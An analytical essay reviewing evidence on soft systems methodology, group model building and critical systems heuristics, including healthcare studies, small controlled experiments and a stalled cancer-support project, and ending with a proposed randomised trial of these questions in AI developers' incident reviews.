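Researchers used SSM so inconsistently in these studies that they hardly tested the same method. They built models of purposeful activity in 33 studies, but only 17 studies described comparing the models with the real situation, which is the reason for building them. In 21 studies, stakeholders did at least some of the work themselves, such as drawing the rich picture. In another 22, they only supplied information. Patients, relatives or their representatives took part in 14 studies.

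Only five studies reported that people had carried out the proposed improvements. In another 20, researchers analysed a problem and proposed improvements, and in eight they only analysed the problem.

| What people changed | Reported result |
|---|---|
| How a multidisciplinary team worked | The team functioned better three years later, with the new model at least partly in place |
| A critical care unit adopted the principles of "high reliability" organisations | The share of patients discharged alive with stable vital signs rose from 93.8% to 99.5% |
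| A clinic used simple scheduling rules to reduce missed appointments | Patients waited less time |
| A mental health service ran a ten-month programme on how it gathered and used knowledge | The service had new structures and procedures |
| A surgical unit made shift lengths more flexible | Staff cancelled fewer operations because of expected overtime |

The critical care result is the most impressive, because the share of patients who did not leave in that condition fell from 6.2% to 0.5%. But the project combined SSM with mindfulness, and used both to introduce principles that came from elsewhere. A before-and-after comparison also can't show what would have happened without the project. In the first study in the table, the researchers said they could not tell whether SSM had caused the improvement.

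The scheduling rules might have worked equally well if a manager had copied them from another clinic, so shorter waits are better evidence for the rules than for the method that led to them. Augustsson and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report four results separately: whether people understood the problem better, whether they formulated improvements, whether they carried them out, and whether the improvements helped. Existing studies mostly report the first two.

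The count of five studies out of 49 shows how little anyone knows about the later steps. It is not a 10% success rate, because some researchers never intended to change anything and others may have published before the changes happened.

### Comparisons with ordinary meetings

Most controlled research concerns group model building, in which a facilitator helps a group draw the feedback loops behind a problem. This method belongs to system dynamics, so the research is only indirect evidence about SSM or critical systems heuristics (CSH), but all three can involve a facilitated discussion organised around a model or a set of questions. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987. According to O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, Scott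 and colleagues found that the method changes participants and supports consensus, but that the research had "not yet been translated into changing practice".

Experiments that compare group model building with an ordinary meeting are less encouraging. In *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues gave 26 groups of five business students an hour to decide how to rescue the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine with falling profits. Each student ran one department and had information specific to it. Thirteen groups drew a diagram with a facilitator, and the other 13 held a normal meeting chaired by one of the students. Afterwards the students rated the discussion, and the researchers ran each group's decision through a simulation of the magazine. The facilitated groups rated their discussions no more highly, were no more satisfied and made no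 better decisions.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With 13 groups per side, a test of the decisions would reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, enough to put the average facilitated group ahead of 84% of the comparison groups. The facilitated students also had to learn an unfamiliar procedure within the hour. Students whose facilitator had more experience gave higher ratings, but there were only five facilitators, so the difference may reflect the individual facilitators more than their experience.

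A later experiment, *Potential benefits of model use in group model building* (McCardle‐Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, 2018), used the same magazine to look more closely at understanding. In its four conditions, participants read the minutes of a meeting, built a diagram, received a finished diagram, or received the diagram with every department's information. Using a model did not affect how much importance they gave to the critical information, how well they understood the structure of the problem, or how confident they were. Understanding the structure is close to what a diagnosis requires, so this result counts against the second claim, at least for short exercises with students.

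Lami and Tavella (2019), in *On the usefulness of soft OR models in decision making*, compared three workshops of master's students, one using SSM, one using the strategic choice approach and one using neither. They found that the approaches varied in usefulness. But each approach was tested in only one workshop, so the difference could easily have come from the students.

Comparisons of real decisions are even rarer. Dwyer and Stave (2008), in *Group model building wins*, followed two teams that worked on urban growth in Las Vegas over the same two years. One used group model building and the other had ordinary facilitation. The paper reports clear evidence in favour of model building, but the model-building team held 41 meetings and the other held 21, and the extra meetings might have helped whatever the method.

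O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of learning from system dynamics models. Eight measured how well people made decisions, all in laboratory experiments. The review found no field evidence that working with a model improves real decisions. Readers also can't safely infer better decisions from better understanding. In one line of laboratory research, people with more accurate ideas of the key relationships made better decisions, but an earlier review had concluded that neither understanding nor performance predicts the other.

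### A project that stalled

Disappointing projects are seldom published, so an account of one from Bournemouth University is useful. Evans and Sadd (2022), in *Critical Systems Thinking*, describe a 16-month inquiry into support for people with cancer in south-west England, particularly help with physical activity. Patients, health professionals, providers and policy staff led it together, using a systems methodology in which a group examines its circumstances, values and viewpoints, activities and means. They wanted to raise the rate at which patients were referred to support from 10% to 20%.

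The group designed a new referral process and a "Hub of Practice" for support services. But at several points the workshops stalled because participants had nothing more to offer, and the facilitator and project team filled the gaps. When they tried to put the hub into operation, they found that the design left out necessary activities. Evans and Sadd also report notable successes, but their abstract doesn't say whether the referral rate rose.

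The team then used CSH to review what had gone wrong. The review may have produced useful lessons, but it can't show that asking the same questions earlier would have prevented the trouble, because the reviewers already knew where the design had failed. Attendance is also poor evidence of participation. In this case the facilitators had supplied some of the ideas, which a list of participants would not show.

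### Why managers seldom adopt the methods

After half a century, the methods have a steady following among specialists but are little used in ordinary management. Kogetsidis (2025), in *Dealing with complexity*, reviewed 15 years of published applications and found that the main problem structuring methods had remained popular, often combined with mathematical techniques. They were well established in Europe but still not as widely accepted in the United States. Popularity among people who publish applications and indifference among managers are both weak evidence about whether the methods work.

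In *Ways of Seeing Wholes*, Charlton (2021) used the methods in a British city council, a British charity, and a manufacturer and a retailer in Romania to study why managers take them up or reject them. Managers were more interested when people in the organisation disputed and no longer trusted an assumption that had guided its decisions. They saw less need for a new perspective while the old one still seemed to work. This suggests that OpenAI would have been more receptive to the methods after the GPT-4o update, when users' approval no longer looked like good evidence of quality, than in the weeks before it.

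Charlton also found that managers wanted help thinking about the future, but became reluctant if the analysis seemed likely to commit them to detailed plans for circumstances nobody could foresee. A facilitator could ask for one decision and a review date instead of trying to redesign the whole organisation.

Time is another barrier. *A Bibliographic and Visual Exploration of the Historic Impact* (Warren, Sauser and Nowicki, 2019) covers 286 publications on SSM and reports complaints that it is slow and hard to use with stakeholders. It also reports that research on SSM's effectiveness is limited, partly because some analysts find such research onerous. Shortening the process may not help. Gerrits et al. (2017) tested two ways of saving time on group model building in a public organisation: having clients instead of an expert make the preliminary model, and including only similar people in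 the group. These shortcuts worsened most of the results, so a busy developer may have to choose between a slow inquiry and a quicker one that works less well.

### Why good evaluations are rare

An evaluator usually sees one method used once, by one facilitator, in a situation that will not recur. White (2006), in *Evaluating problem-structuring methods*, describes these methods as complex interventions meant to produce change at many levels, from individuals to whole systems. If one company's inquiry succeeds and another's fails, the difference could come from the method, the facilitator's skill, a sympathetic executive or luck.

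Midgley, Cavana and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a new framework for evaluating systemic problem structuring methods*, set out the objections to controlled trials. Students in a laboratory don't have to live with their decisions, so they may not behave like people whose jobs or homes are at stake. Outside the laboratory, some researchers think it unethical to use a community with a real problem as a control group. Others doubt that two situations can be similar enough to compare.

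The laboratory objection is strong when the question is whether opponents can reach an accommodation. The other two objections are weaker. A randomised trial needs only enough situations for their differences to average out, so no two have to be identical. And withholding a method is clearly unfair only if the method helps, which is what the trial would test.

Authors also tend to report their own projects. Midgley and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that most claims of success rest on the researchers' personal reflections. Even honest authors can mislead readers if they publish selectively. Suppose 40 of 100 projects succeed, and facilitators publish half of the successes and a tenth of the failures. Readers will find 20 successes and six failures, an apparent success rate of 77%, and reading more papers selected this way would not correct the error.

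Follow-up interviews strengthen the evidence a little. *Understanding the Contribution and Challenges of Using Soft Systems Methodology* (2017) reports interviews with senior members of 16 public agencies four months after an SSM project. Such interviews can show whether people think the benefits lasted, but not what would have happened without SSM.

### Judging the methods by learning in context

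Checkland argued that confidence in a methodology should grow slowly, as people use it in many different situations. Midgley and colleagues tried to make this more systematic. In their framework, evaluators examine how the context, the participants' purposes, the method and the outcomes affected one another, and treat the researcher as part of the situation. After a workshop, participants answer a questionnaire that includes 14 fixed questions about what the method should achieve and 13 about what can go wrong. Researchers then discuss the results with stakeholders.

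In *Towards a New Framework for Evaluating Systemic and Participative Methods*, Midgley (2007) called for a long-term international programme to compare methods in this way. By 2013, more than 80 practitioners in 22 countries had agreed to try the framework. Its developers had checked across several projects that people would complete the questionnaire sensibly, but had not yet tested whether it measured what it was meant to measure or gave consistent results.

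The framework is well suited to the first of the four claims. Participants know whether they had a chance to speak and whether they came to understand an opponent. A local evaluation can also show that a method suited one group and not another. Participants' answers are still incomplete, because people often don't notice that their ideas have changed, as O'Neill and colleagues report from an earlier study.

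It is much less informative about the other claims. Someone who has attended one workshop can't say whether a different method, or a good ordinary meeting, would have produced a better decision. Midgley and colleagues hope to overcome this by collecting many cases, assuming that differences in context will average out. That happens only if the choice of method is unrelated to the context. Suppose experienced facilitators are always rated 4.2 and beginners 3.2, whichever method they use. If experienced facilitators run 80% of the workshops with method A and 20% of those with method B, A will average 4.0 and B 3.4. Collecting more workshops won't remove this gap, even though the methods are equally good.

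A researcher using the framework could also explain away a failure by blaming the context for a fault in the method or in their own skills. Midgley and colleagues acknowledge this, and they include participants' answers partly as a check on it.

They accept controlled experiments for some technical questions, such as whether a computer captures more of a group's statements than a flip chart. A similar question is whether a set of questions helps engineers find more of the causes in an incident file.

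### A trial that AI developers could run

The trial would compare two ways of reviewing the same incident. Teams of three, such as two engineers and a product manager, would receive a file of logs, test results, release records and complaints. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would carry out their standard technical review. The others would do the same review and also answer about a dozen questions from SSM and CSH, such as who would object to calling the behaviour a fault and who bears the consequences without having had a say. All teams would have the same time limit and could use the AI assistants they use at work.

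The organisers need to know the causes, so they should use an invented incident or a real one that the company has investigated thoroughly but never published. The GPT-4o update would be unsuitable because many participants would have read OpenAI's explanation. Engineers and people affected by the incident would agree on a reference list of causes before the trial starts.

Choosing what goes into the file is itself a boundary judgement, so the organisers could give some documents and interview transcripts only to teams that ask for them. In the landlord letters case, a team would see the tenants' complaints only if it thought to ask for them.

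Each team should review three incidents. It would review the first in its usual way, before the random assignment, as a baseline. Of the other two, one would involve a real conflict over aims and one would be a purely technical fault. If teams with the extra questions report a conflict in the technical case, the questions are producing false alarms.

Two people would score each report independently, without knowing which kind of review produced it. An editor would first put all the reports into the same format and remove terms such as "root definition" that would reveal the kind of review.

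| Measure | How to score it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Causes found | Share of the reference list, with unsupported causes counted separately | Teams may list everything they can think of |
| Affected groups named | Groups for which the team identifies a specific effect that the evidence supports | The extra questions ask for such groups directly |
| Remedies chosen | A rating of whether the team's three main remedies would deal with the causes, and whether someone has the authority to carry them out | Scorers may favour either technical or social remedies |
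| Time cost | Hours worked by everyone, including any facilitator | Organisers may forget preparation time |

The main measure should be which remedies teams choose. Teams asked about affected groups will almost certainly name more of them simply because they were asked, so a longer list would not be evidence that the method works.

In an invented example of the results, standard teams might find five of ten causes in nine person-hours, while teams with the questions find six in 13.5. The additional cause takes 4.5 more person-hours to find, which is worthwhile if it prevents a serious harm. But if unsupported causes also rise from one to three, the share of correct causes in a report falls from 83% (five of six) to 67% (six of nine), and engineers will spend more time on false leads.

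To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate improvement of half a standard deviation, the organisers would need about 64 teams in each half of the trial. They could reduce this number by adjusting for teams' baseline scores on the first incident. If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with later scores, the trial would need 64 × (1 − 0.6²), or about 41 teams in each half. That is 82 teams and 246 people in total, so several developers might have to take part. A pilot with 20 teams could check that the files and scoring work, but the organisers should not use it to judge whether the questions work.

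Extra attention could also help teams, regardless of what they are asked. To check for this, a third set of teams could answer the same number of general questions, such as "What else might have contributed?" Organisers could separate the effect of the questions from that of the person asking them by borrowing the design of *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes*, in which 48 groups had a facilitator, a computer system, both or neither. Either addition would require more teams.

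This trial would test diagnosis and the choice of remedies, but not whether the parties to a dispute would accept a remedy. A poor result for a dozen written questions would not show that a full inquiry with the people affected would fail.

Testing outcomes requires real incidents. For field studies, O'Neill and colleagues suggest a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually receives the method, at different times. A developer with 12 product teams could introduce the questions to three randomly chosen teams each quarter and compare the teams that had started with those still waiting. This would largely meet the ethical objection to a control group. Serious incidents would probably be too rare to compare, so the developer could instead measure how often teams reopen a repair within 90 days and ask the people who complained whether the repair solved their problem.
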